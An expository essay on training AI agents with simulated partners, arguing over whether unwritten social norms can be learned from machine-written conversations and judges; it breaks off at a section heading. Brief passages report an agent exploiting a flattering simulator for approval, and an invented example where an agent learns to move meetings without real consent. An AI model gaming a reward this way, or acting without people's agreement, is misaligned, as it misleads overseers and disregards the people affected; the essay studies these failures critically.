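# The Circularity of Training AI Agents on Norms Acted Out by Simulated Partners

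## Simulated partners, norms and tacit competence

A simulated partner is a language model that plays a person while developers train or test another AI system. It may play a customer with a complaint, a colleague working on the same document, or a stranger trying to buy a second-hand chair for less than the asking price. When it plays the user of an AI assistant, researchers call it a user simulator. The system being trained or tested is the agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps by writing messages or operating software. Agents now usually run on language models too.

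When an agent trains with a simulated partner, machines write both sides of the conversation, although the agent will later talk with people. Much of what people expect of one another in conversation is unwritten, such as when to speak and how blunt to be. It is unclear how much of this an agent can learn from another model. That depends on how the training works and on what an unwritten rule is.

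### Why developers simulate people

Practice with people is slow and expensive. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used roughly 100,000 conversations in a single training run, which took about three days on one machine with eight graphics processors. To get the opinions of real people, they recruited 283 participants. Simulated users are also safer to practice on, because a half-trained model can give bad advice and they can't be harmed by it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) presents simulators as a way to improve an assistant before real users meet it.

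*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that simulate an agent's surroundings in text, ranks sources of training data on a scale where cheaper sources are less realistic. Simia, a system in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the environment at once, is near the low-cost end. It generated more than 90,000 artificial steps of interaction from a handful of seed examples.

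The practice is recent, dating mostly from 2023. *Generative Agents* (2023) populated a small virtual town with 25 characters controlled by a language model, as believable stand-ins for people in immersive worlds, conversation rehearsals and design prototyping. In the same year, Ruibo Liu and colleagues used a simulated society to train language models in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) traces their idea to the way people learn social norms and come to agree on value judgments through discussion. In autumn 2023, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues published *SOTOPIA*, a set of social scenarios for measuring how well models handle other parties' goals, and suggested that it might also be used for training. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained ordinary assistants with simulated users so that they would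 draw out what a user wants instead of answering passively. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on SOTOPIA's scenarios in *Sotopia-RL*.

### One training loop, step by step

The experiment by Suh and colleagues is a simple example of the mechanism. It starts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model condenses each conversation into a short statement of what the user wanted, called the intent, such as turning a website into a PDF. Only the simulator is given the intent, in its instructions. The agent has to infer it from the conversation, as it would with real users, who seldom put everything into their first message.

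Next the simulator writes a user's message and the agent answers. In some versions, the opening message comes from the real conversation and the simulator takes over from the second turn. In the PDF conversation, the chatbot gave a list of instructions and the user replied, "Can you do that for me?" A reply like that changes the direction of the conversation, and the agent has to adapt. The exchange continues until the simulator produces an end-of-conversation marker or the two sides reach the limit of five turns each.

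Suh and colleagues describe the user, human or simulated, as the environment's transition function. Given the conversation so far and the agent's latest answer, the user determines the next situation the agent faces. In chess, the rules and the opponent do this. With a simulated user, a language model does it, and the agent can learn only from the reactions that model produces.

Two other language models then judge the finished conversation, knowing the hidden intent. Each gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for how well the answers fit the intent, how useful they were and how clear they were, but the rubric doesn't include tact. The agent's reward is the average of the two scores.

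Last comes the update. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's internal parameters so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more probable. Suh and colleagues use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares conversations that began in the same way. The agent conducts five conversations from one opening. If conversation *i* earns the reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its weight in the update is, in the standard form of the method,

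*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

For five conversations with rewards of 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the mean is 6.4, so the update makes the answers in the conversation that scored 8 more likely and those in the one that scored 5 less likely. Each round uses 64 openings with five conversations each, or 320 conversations, and a run lasts about 300 rounds.

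Two sorts of model can play the user in this loop. A role-play simulator is an ordinary assistant model with instructions to act as a user. In this experiment, the instructions come from *CollabLLM*. They tell the model that it is a human and not an AI, and that it should keep its early requests vague to save effort and occasionally misspell a word or get a date wrong. Some versions add a persona, such as a user in a hurry who skips "please" and "thank you". All five conversations in a group then get the same persona, because otherwise an agent paired with the impatient user would look worse than one paired with an easier partner. A learned simulator is a model trained further on real users' messages, so that it continues a conversation more as they would. Role-play is more common because it is simple and needs no human data.

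Training for social skill works the same way, except that the partner also has a goal. In one scenario from Zhou and colleagues, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80 and the seller's is to get $90, and neither sees the other's goal. A judge model then scores both on seven dimensions, including how far each reached its goal and whether it broke any social rules. The scale for social rules runs from −10 to 0, so being polite can only keep an agent from losing points.

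Yu and colleagues turn such scores into a training signal for individual remarks. A single remark in a negotiation is only loosely connected to the outcome, so a language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each remark contributed. Multiplying this estimate by the conversation's score gives the remark its own reward, so a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 earns 4. The final reward also includes other dimensions, such as whether the remark helped the relationship. Using models to produce the practice dialogues and assign the credit saves the expense of human annotators, but it also means that no person reacts to anything the agent does in the process.

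### Norms and conventions

A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which a community upholds through its reactions. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) gives the examples of queueing, splitting bills and keeping one's voice down in public. In most places no law requires people to queue, but others will complain, or at least stare, if someone walks straight to the front. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have adopted a norm use it both to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's. Children learn many norms without anyone deliberately teaching them.

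Sanctions, the reactions that uphold a norm, often carry very little information. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) points out that people tend to mark a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, and frequently do not say which rule was broken. Many of the rules are also arbitrary. Communities enforce dress codes and greeting rituals even though these do nothing for anyone's material welfare, so a newcomer cannot deduce them from what would be sensible.

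A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem and could have been otherwise. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). The stock example is the side of the road on which people drive. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, and badly if they choose differently. In game theory, these two good outcomes are called equilibria, because neither driver gains by switching alone. Nothing in the situation favours one over the other, so a visitor to a new country has to look at what the locals do. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the similar example of greetings, where a group can shake hands, bow or kiss on the cheek as long as everybody settles on the same one.

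Regular behavior is not enough to make a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007) observes that everyone eats and sleeps, but nobody does so by convention. People can also form a convention without explicit agreement, as in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without discussing it.

The two categories overlap. Driving on the correct side is a convention and also a norm, since other people will object to a driver who departs from it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer skilful woodworking as a case of a norm without a convention: people encourage it, but it owes its form partly to what makes a piece of furniture stable. (They define conventions a little differently from Lewis, as patterns that people reproduce because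 of the weight of precedent. The driving example fits both definitions.)

### Norms that nobody can write down

A tacit norm is one that people follow and enforce but cannot fully put into words. The usual example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Members of one community will give different figures for the right distance, or show it with their hands, but they mostly agree on when somebody is too close. The distance also varies between cultures. Leibo and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which Japanese participants sat farther apart while talking than Venezuelans did, with Americans in between.

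Leibo and colleagues call norms of this sort implicit and contrast them with explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, for which a community has a standard wording. A law may be vague and still be explicit, because everyone can start from the same words when reasoning about a new case, as a court does. People apply implicit norms by recognition. Diners in a country with tipping can tell that a tip is too small without being able to state the formula, which would have to account for the kind of restaurant, the service and the location. The two kinds of norm can also conflict. If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but traffic moves at 75, a driver who obeys the limit may be honked at by the driver behind.

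*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the theory, adds a mechanism. It models a person as having something like a language model in the head, which continues the present situation in the way experience has made most likely. An explicit norm affects behaviour when the person calls it to mind, because it then becomes part of the context being continued. An implicit norm is already stored in the strengths of the connections, so it affects behaviour whether or not the person is thinking of it. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit, which would explain why adults lower their voices indoors without reciting a rule to themselves.

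Whether brains work like this is a question for neuroscience, but the distinction is close to literal for language models, which have a context (the text they are given) and parameters (the values learned in training). A role-play simulator's instructions are part of its context. A norm that nobody can write down can't be included in those instructions, so if the simulator follows it at all, the norm must already be in the parameters of the underlying assistant model.

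### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Norm knowledge is the ability to say or predict what a norm requires. Norm adoption means acting on the norm, unprompted, when the situation calls for it. A model can have norm knowledge even though an agent built on it has not adopted the norm. Suppose a team adds an AI agent to its group chat to keep track of tasks. In a questionnaire, the underlying model correctly answers that it is rude to interrupt a colleague who is telling the others about a death in the family, and it explains why well. A week later, a colleague tells the chat about a death in the family, and the agent posts a reminder about Thursday's deadline between two messages of condolence.

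People, too, can know a norm without adopting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the norms a person avows from those the person has internalized, and reports research suggesting that people who have internalized the norm against breaking promises need self-control to break one. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models predict everyday norms more accurately than individual people do. But knowing a norm does not guarantee that a model has adopted it. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural norms, reports that a model can pick the right option from a list and still write an answer that goes against it.

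Neither term covers a newcomer who doesn't yet know the local norms. Wynn and colleagues use "normative competence" for the ability to discover from behaviour and sanctions what a community expects, and to adjust. This ability can fail in people too. Leibo and colleagues recount how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, misunderstood their repeated warnings against displays of emotion, so that they had to show their disapproval more and more strongly. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will generally take on its norms, provided they can tell which actions are sanctions and have habits of prediction close enough to those of the group.

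Training an agent with simulated partners may be circular. If a simulated partner lacks a tacit norm, it will not react as a person would when the agent breaks that norm, so the agent cannot learn the norm from it. If a model of the same kind then plays the user in the test, or scores it, the agent can pass without anyone noticing that it has not learned the norm.

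## The circularity argument and the replies to it

Written out in steps, the argument that such training is circular runs as follows.

1. While an agent trains with simulated partners, it can learn a norm only from its partner's reactions and from the reward.
2. Language models produce both the reactions and the reward.
3. Those models lack part of the competence that people have with unwritten norms.
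4. The agent therefore cannot acquire that part in training.
5. A test with the same models as partners and judges will not show that it is missing.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises and the other two are conclusions. Step 1 is too strong, because an agent built on a language model has learned from a great deal of human text before its first practice conversation. Step 1 is more plausible for norms that the agent has not learned from text, or has learned but does not act on. Step 2 describes how developers build a fully simulated loop, so nobody disputes it, although some loops include a little human material, such as the real opening messages that Suh and colleagues used. Step 3 is an empirical claim about what models can do.

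For those norms, the partner's reactions may matter even more to an agent than to a person. *NormGym* (2026) is a testbed in which agents have to infer a community's unfamiliar norms by interacting with its members. Current agents learned only from their own violations, and not from other members' violations or compliance. A new employee can learn from the cold look a colleague gets for taking a phone call in a meeting. An agent that can't learn this way needs somebody to react to its own mistakes, so when a simulated partner lets a mistake pass, the agent loses a chance to learn the norm.

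### The argument in terms of information

The data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, gives the argument a mathematical form. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Suppose a visitor knows that the people of a town greet each other with either a handshake or a bow, and thinks the two equally likely. The visitor is missing one bit of information. A photograph of two residents shaking hands would supply that bit, but a photograph of an empty street would supply no information about the greeting, and enlarging or retouching it would not add any.

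Now let *X* be the norms of a community, *M* everything in the agent, the simulator and the judge model before training starts (including their instructions), and *A* the agent after training. If nothing else enters the loop, *X* can influence *A* only through *M*:

*X* → *M* → *A*, and therefore *I*(*X*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*).

The trained agent can't contain more information about the community than all the models together contained at the start. A weak agent can still learn a good deal from a simulator that contains more of that information than it does.

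Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to repeated training on synthetic data, meaning training material from an automated process. They call a loop information-closed if each new model learns only from the output of the one before. If *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the model after round *t*, then *I*(*X*; *Z<sub>t+1</sub>*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z<sub>t</sub>*). At best the information about *X* stays level, and in practice some of it leaks away through finite samples and imperfect training. Chance variation between conversations gives the model more to choose from but tells it nothing about *X*. An information-open loop also has an external signal *S*, such as fresh human data or the result of running a program, and the bound becomes

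*I*(*X*; *Z<sub>t+1</sub>*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z<sub>t</sub>*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z<sub>t</sub>*).

The last term is what *S* adds about *X* for somebody who already has everything in *Z<sub>t</sub>*.

Li, Sun and Deng give an example from their own work. They trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what standards the answer should meet, and then to check the answer against them, with no outside standard for comparison. In each further round, the judge learned from its own earlier verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round looked reasonable on its own, so nothing inside the loop revealed the drift.

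The paper recommends holding the reference fixed, for instance by using a judge model that does not change during training. For norms, this solves only part of the problem. A frozen judge can't drift, but by the paper's own formula it adds something only if it has information about *X* that the agent lacks. If it starts with no information about what a particular team means by silence, it will still have none in the last round.

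The inequality also has an important limit, which is that it ignores the work of figuring things out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could deduce all the good chess openings from the rules, but real players have to discover them. AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules without any human games, ended up with megabytes of strategy in its parameters. Classical information theory seems to count this as little or no new information.

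Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They show that computation can increase it. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict patterns that grow from simple rules on a row of binary cells. The models quickly learned to predict the patterns from one rule perfectly, but could not predict those from another at all, however long they trained. A third rule produced patterns with enough structure that the models kept improving as they trained.

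So the inequality limits what an agent can know about a community, but not what it can work out from the facts it has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that computation cannot create information about an external mechanism but can make more of the existing information accessible. By computation alone, an agent cannot learn whether people in a particular town shake hands or bow. But it might well work out from general reading that someone who has just had bad news would rather not hear about a deadline. Many norms involve both kinds of knowledge. It may be obvious that a group needs some signal for ending a meeting, but impossible to deduce which signal this group uses.

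### Why self-play works in chess

AlphaZero is the obvious objection to any general suspicion of machines teaching machines. It trained by playing against copies of itself, so its only partner never knew more than it did. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024) grants that deep learning is the undisputed champion at games with exhaustively defined rules. A system can learn to beat anyone within a day or two by playing millions of games and recording which moves led to victory. This works because the rules determine who won, so a checkmate is a correct signal even when both players are incompetent.

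In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) generalises the point to closed systems, where an agent improves without outside input while an outside observer assesses its performance. The agent needs enough computing power, experience that covers the situations the observer cares about, and feedback that continues to agree with the observer's judgement. The agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but nothing in the system corrects the feedback. Schaul is optimistic about what closed systems could achieve if they met these conditions. However, his worked example comes from mathematics, where a proof checker decides whether a proof is valid, and he concedes that this avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that the systems from AlphaGo to AlphaProof pair a network that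 proposes with an exact checker, and that such a loop improves only at what the checker tests.

Norms have no such checker, because the reactions of a community's members make an action right or wrong, much as the rules of chess make a position checkmate. If models supply all the reactions, a norm may well emerge, and an agent may learn it correctly, but it will be the norm of a community of models. A similar problem occurs in cooperative games, where agents trained through self-play can develop private conventions that are useless with partners they haven't trained with.

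An agent may also pick up habits that are not norms even among its partners, and simulated users have many such habits. Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer agent into a community that enforced a norm, for example that replies should contain a smiley. Individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced, such as writing everything in lower case. The newcomer tended to copy the quirks along with the norm, even when it had a correct description of the norm.

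Feedback from a model, unlike the result of a chess game, can also be exploited through flattery. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that ordinary simulators tend to agree with an agent's errors, and that an agent in training can take advantage of this by seeking the simulator's approval instead of real success.

### Three ways for the lesson to fail

When an agent finishes training without having learned a norm, the cause may be the simulator's knowledge, the simulator's behavior, or the judge model's rewards.

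A simulator that lacks the norm will not react when the agent breaks it, or will react differently from how people would. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found signs of the second problem when it compared models' answers with people's about how observers feel and act after somebody breaks a norm. The models expected more intervention than people did, endorsed more confrontational responses, and linked anger, contempt and disgust more closely. A simulated colleague built on such a model might rebuke the agent where a real one would change the subject, so the agent would get no practice in recognising that subtler cue.

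A simulator can also describe a norm correctly but fail to act on it. For example, a model might answer in a questionnaire that people resent interruptions, then thank the agent for interrupting when it plays the user. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, study the tendency behind this, which they call assistant bias. Simulators cooperate and pursue the goal of the task even when instructed to play a role. The researchers compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue, and found a direction that corresponds to the user role. Shifting the activations in that direction made the model behave more like a user, which suggests that it was already capable of some of this behaviour. The shift could also exaggerate the behaviour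 and override the profile of the individual user the model was meant to play.

Even if the simulator reacts exactly as a person would, the judge model may leave that reaction out of its score. For example, a simulated user writes "never mind, I'll do it myself", and a judge with a rubric about accuracy and clarity still gives the conversation an 8. The user's annoyance then has no effect on what the agent learns.

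A developer can identify the fault by asking the model about the norm, watching it play the user, and checking whether the judge's scores fall when the simulated user takes offence. If none of the models has learned the norm, people must supply it. If the simulator has learned the norm but doesn't act on it, steering or further training might be enough. If the judge overlooks the reaction, it may only need a better rubric.

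### An example: what silence means

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent in a team chat proposes moving a meeting, and nobody answers. It can go ahead, or it can first ask whether everyone agrees. Going ahead scores +1 if the team consented and −2 if it did not. Asking incurs a 0.2 penalty for bothering the team, and the agent then moves the meeting only if the team consents. In simulation, silence means consent 95% of the time. Among the people on this team, it means consent only 30% of the time. Otherwise, somebody hasn't read the message, or dislikes the idea and hopes it will be dropped.

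| | Silence means consent | Average reward for going ahead | Average reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated team | 95% | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.75 |
| Human team | 30% | 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 2 = −1.10 | 0.30 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.10 |

Training in simulation teaches the agent to go ahead. When tested in the same simulation, it scores 0.85, higher than a more considerate agent would, but with people it loses an average of 1.1 per proposal. More practice in simulation won't help, because random errors in a training signal tend to cancel out, as Li, Sun and Deng note, but a systematic error, such as simulated partners' constant readiness to consent, pushes every update in the same direction.

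A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to teach the agent the right behavior. If silence means consent with probability *p*, going ahead earns 3*p* − 2 and asking earns *p* − 0.2, so asking is better when *p* is below 0.9. A simulator in which silence means consent 85% of the time would be badly wrong about this team but would still teach the agent to ask. However, a developer can't tell whether an error is harmless without some idea of what people do.

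All three faults can produce the bad habit. The simulator may never have learned that silence can mean reluctance. Or it may be able to explain this but still agree to everything when it plays a colleague. Or the simulated team may be completely accurate, consenting 30% of the time and complaining otherwise, while the judge model gives +1 whenever the meeting moves. Going ahead then scores 1.0 and asking scores 0.1, so the agent learns the bad habit even though the simulator is accurate.

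One precaution is a cross-simulator test, which pairs the agent with a different simulator from the one it trained with. This helps only to the extent that different models make different mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 opinion questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. When they agreed, they could all be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. A correction estimated from people's answers in seven of the countries cut the average error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The 58% figure may not hold for conduct in a conversation, which is very different from answering an opinion survey, but checking one model against another would still miss any errors they share.

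Some shared errors cancel in comparisons. Zerhoudi found that 65% of the common error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled when one country was compared with another. In the silence example, the error doesn't cancel when two agents are ranked in the same simulator. The simulator's score is 1.95 points too high for the agent that goes ahead and only 0.65 too high for the agent that asks, so the ranking is reversed.

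### Polanyi, Collins and Wittgenstein

The reasons for expecting machines to lack some of this competence are older than language models. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes his example that people can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi also discussed the police kits that witnesses use to assemble a likeness from drawn noses and hairlines. Chuma and colleagues explain that such a kit communicates a face only because the witness can match the parts against a memory that no words would capture.

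Collins studied tacit knowledge among scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser in the 1970s. Written instructions were available, but Thornton cites his finding that nobody managed to copy the laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who had the knowledge. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

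- Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. People keep secrets, or it doesn't occur to them that a newcomer needs to be told.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for the curve that a rider has to steer, and although no human could ride by it, a robot might.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but not judge how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable.

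Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is not a prophecy and that some genius may explain collective knowledge tomorrow. Most real skills involve all three kinds at once.

Relational knowledge is easy to give simulated partners, since a developer who realises that a norm is missing may be able to fix it with a line in the simulator's instructions. Somatic knowledge hardly matters to an agent that writes messages. The circularity argument is therefore about collective knowledge. Collins suggests that models might have too little of it because they have had no primary socialisation, the early years in a family when a child acquires language and moral understanding together. Developers instead correct a model's conduct after it has learned language.

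Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules suggest why longer instructions might not close the gap. Told to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, almost everyone writes 10, 12, 14, 16. But "the same way" could mean other things, and so could "add 2", which somebody might take to mean putting a 2 on the end, giving 82, 822, 8222. Any further rule to exclude these readings would also need interpreting. In some settings the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?", from a cheering chant. Collins concludes that people know how to go on because they share a form of life. The meaning of "urgent" in an instruction such as "don't interrupt unless it's urgent" depends on the same kind of background.

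Thornton disputes this use of Wittgenstein, who rejected the idea that an explanation by examples leaves the learner to guess something essential. Wittgenstein wrote, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." If examples can be enough for a learner who responds to them normally, it matters a great deal that a language model has seen more examples of conversation than any person.

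Collins's taxonomy is also of limited use as evidence. Thornton notes that Collins counts mechanising a task as one way of making the knowledge behind it explicit. By that standard, if a machine coped reliably with unwritten norms, those norms would have been explicable all along. Classing a norm as collective tacit knowledge therefore assumes that machines have not mastered it, so the classification can't prove that they haven't.

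### Whether models already have the competence

Critics of the circularity argument can also deny that the models lack much knowledge of norms. People write constantly about how they treat one another, and their emails, chats and forum quarrels are themselves interactions. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues think researchers no longer need to worry about how a cleaning robot could learn to throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. A language model already has this common sense, and one can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Its failures look more like losing track of its role, which is the fault of a simulator that has learned a norm but does not act it out.

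Even Collins offers some support, reporting that in his field "language contains practice". People who immerse themselves deeply enough in a group's talk can pass for members when real members question them, even if they have never done what the group does. If talk can replace practice for people, it might also do so for models.

This is a good reply to the claim that models have no grasp of unwritten norms, but it works less well for norms that leave few traces in writing. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that physicists decide which papers to ignore largely based on spoken discussion that models don't access. Silence is another example, because a chat log contains the messages people sent but seldom the reason somebody sent none. A model could read millions of logs and still have a poor idea of what a lack of replies means in a given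 team.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, answers a more basic doubt, namely whether a network can have tacit knowledge at all. The philosopher Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge as something between a rule that a system has stored explicitly and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. Mere fit is cheap. A program that tells cats from dogs may fit the rule that pointed ears mean cat and equally well the rule that slit pupils do. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

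- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: one internal mechanism is at work in all the cases that fall under the rule.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning share a property that directs them to this mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure, because "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical, because inputs with similar meanings lie close together in a language model's internal space, and this is enough for the model to process them similarly. As evidence of causal systematicity, she cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who found where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed it from Paris to Berlin. The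 model's output then also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the change would have affected only one answer.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary and leaves open whether it amounts to knowledge in a stronger sense. If she is right, nothing about neural networks as such prevents them from storing an unwritten norm. But the Eiffel Tower's location is tacit only in Davies's sense, because nobody can simply read it off the network. It is entirely explicit in Collins's sense, because anyone can state it. A similar experiment on norms would have to find a mechanism that handles, say, awkward silences in many situations, and show that altering it changes the model's behaviour in all of them. Even then, the simulator might not use the mechanism when it plays a user.

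### Practice without new information

Another reply is that the limit on information is real but doesn't matter much. Training might lead an agent to adopt norms it already knows, just as a pianist who practises a familiar piece learns no new notes but plays it better.

When the agent posts a deadline reminder between two messages of condolence, its underlying model already contains the information that this is rude. If the simulated colleagues object and the judge model lowers the score, training can make tactful behaviour more likely without adding any fact about people. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much information an agent contains about a community, not how often the agent acts on that information. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow for norms that the models already encode but the agent neglects.

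The reply holds only if the simulated colleagues object. If assistant bias makes them thank the agent for the reminder instead, practice strengthens the wrong habit. The reply also covers only norms that the models already have. *NormGym* reports that when norms were unfamiliar, training did little to improve the agents' ability to learn from the behaviour of others. Experiments in which people interact with the trained agents are needed to find out how much of the practice remains useful with people.

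### Training models on the output of models

A better-known kind of circularity arises when developers train a model on text or images from an earlier model and repeat this over several generations. Rare cases tend to disappear and the output becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. For example, suppose that one user in twenty goes quiet when annoyed, and that a model learns from 40 conversations how often this happens. The probability that none of the 40 includes such a user is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. In that case, a model that only reproduces the frequencies it has seen will never produce such a user, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output.

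*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round includes too little fresh real data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), repetition alone does not make collapse inevitable. The outcome also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data developers keep in the mix, and how the amount of training data changes over time.

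Filtering the synthetic data is a common safeguard against model collapse, but it can make the problem worse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selection speeds up the collapse if the reference for choosing good examples is incomplete, because the filter then removes rare cases that the reference lacks. A judge model with a narrow standard of good manners could similarly remove behaviour that is unusual but polite.

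The loss can also be hard to detect. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes how the total for a rare category can hold steady or even grow while its typical examples disappear, because distorted versions of common cases fall into the category and replace them. For example, a simulator might still produce the right share of annoyed users, but show their annoyance only by adding an exclamation mark to an ordinary request.

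All this is only an analogy for agents that train with simulated partners, because the simulator is usually a fixed model, there may be only one round, and the agent learns from rewards instead of copying the simulator's text. The analogy becomes closer if developers train new simulators on interaction logs that models partly wrote, or new judges on older judges' verdicts.

### Strong, moderate and weak versions

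The strong version of the claim is that an agent trained only with simulated partners cannot get any better at observing unwritten norms with people. Researchers could test this by training an agent without any human reactions and having people compare its conduct with that of the untrained version, without knowing which was which. If people found the trained agent more considerate in ways that nobody had written into the instructions or the rubric, that one result would refute the strong version. It would not be a surprising result, since practice can plausibly turn knowledge into habit.

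The moderate version allows for that. It holds that simulated practice can bring out norms the models already contain but cannot supply facts about a community that none of them has, and that tests with related models overstate how well the agent will do. The claim about missing facts follows from the data-processing inequality, so an experiment could show only that it makes no practical difference. That would require models to contain nearly everything people expect of one another, including the arbitrary customs of particular groups. The claim about tests is easier to refute, since it would be false if agents scored the same with simulators from other model families as with people, including on norms that the training simulator got wrong.

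The weak version of the argument is only that a good score in simulation is not enough to show that an agent will observe unwritten norms with people. Refuting it would require showing that simulated scores predict scores with human partners across many tasks and communities, even after training has given the agents every chance to exploit the simulator. Showing this would itself require many trials with people.

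## Tests of whether language models hold unwritten norms

The circularity argument assumes that language models lack some of the competence people have with unwritten norms. Some researchers test this by asking models about norms that people already follow, and models do very well. Others invent a norm that appears in no text and test whether a model can infer it from a community's reactions, which models do fairly poorly. A simulated partner has to react as a person would in the middle of a conversation, and neither test quite measures that.

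### Familiar norms

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. The researchers paired 37 everyday behaviours, such as flirting, reading and mumbling, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 people in the United States rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average human rating for every scenario.

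GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, missed the average by 0.68 points per scenario, less than any of the 555 participants. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still beat all but two participants. Three models from later in 2025 did nearly as well. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

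The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. Someone who knows that most people object to dogs in bars, but personally likes them, would answer 8 and count as inaccurate. The researchers reply that ratings of appropriateness mostly reflect a shared standard and only partly personal taste. They suggest a fairer test in which people also predict the average. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no grasp of unwritten norms.

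Participants gave reading in church an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The researchers think the model took this to mean reading a book during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the movies far too low. Mumbling is a considerate way to speak to the person in the next seat during a film, although the word suggests a bad habit. All four overrated kissing at the movies, perhaps because it is common in fiction.

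As in Zerhoudi's opinion surveys, the models tended to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

This design can show that models know a lot about norms, at least American norms that people discuss in writing. It reveals little about norms that nobody would think to describe, because each question already names the behaviour and the situation that matter. A model that reads "mumbling at the movies" doesn't have to notice that somebody is mumbling, or that it matters. The study also doesn't test norm adoption, since a model could give interrupting a mourner a very low rating and still interrupt one in a group chat.

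### Concepts that models cannot pass on

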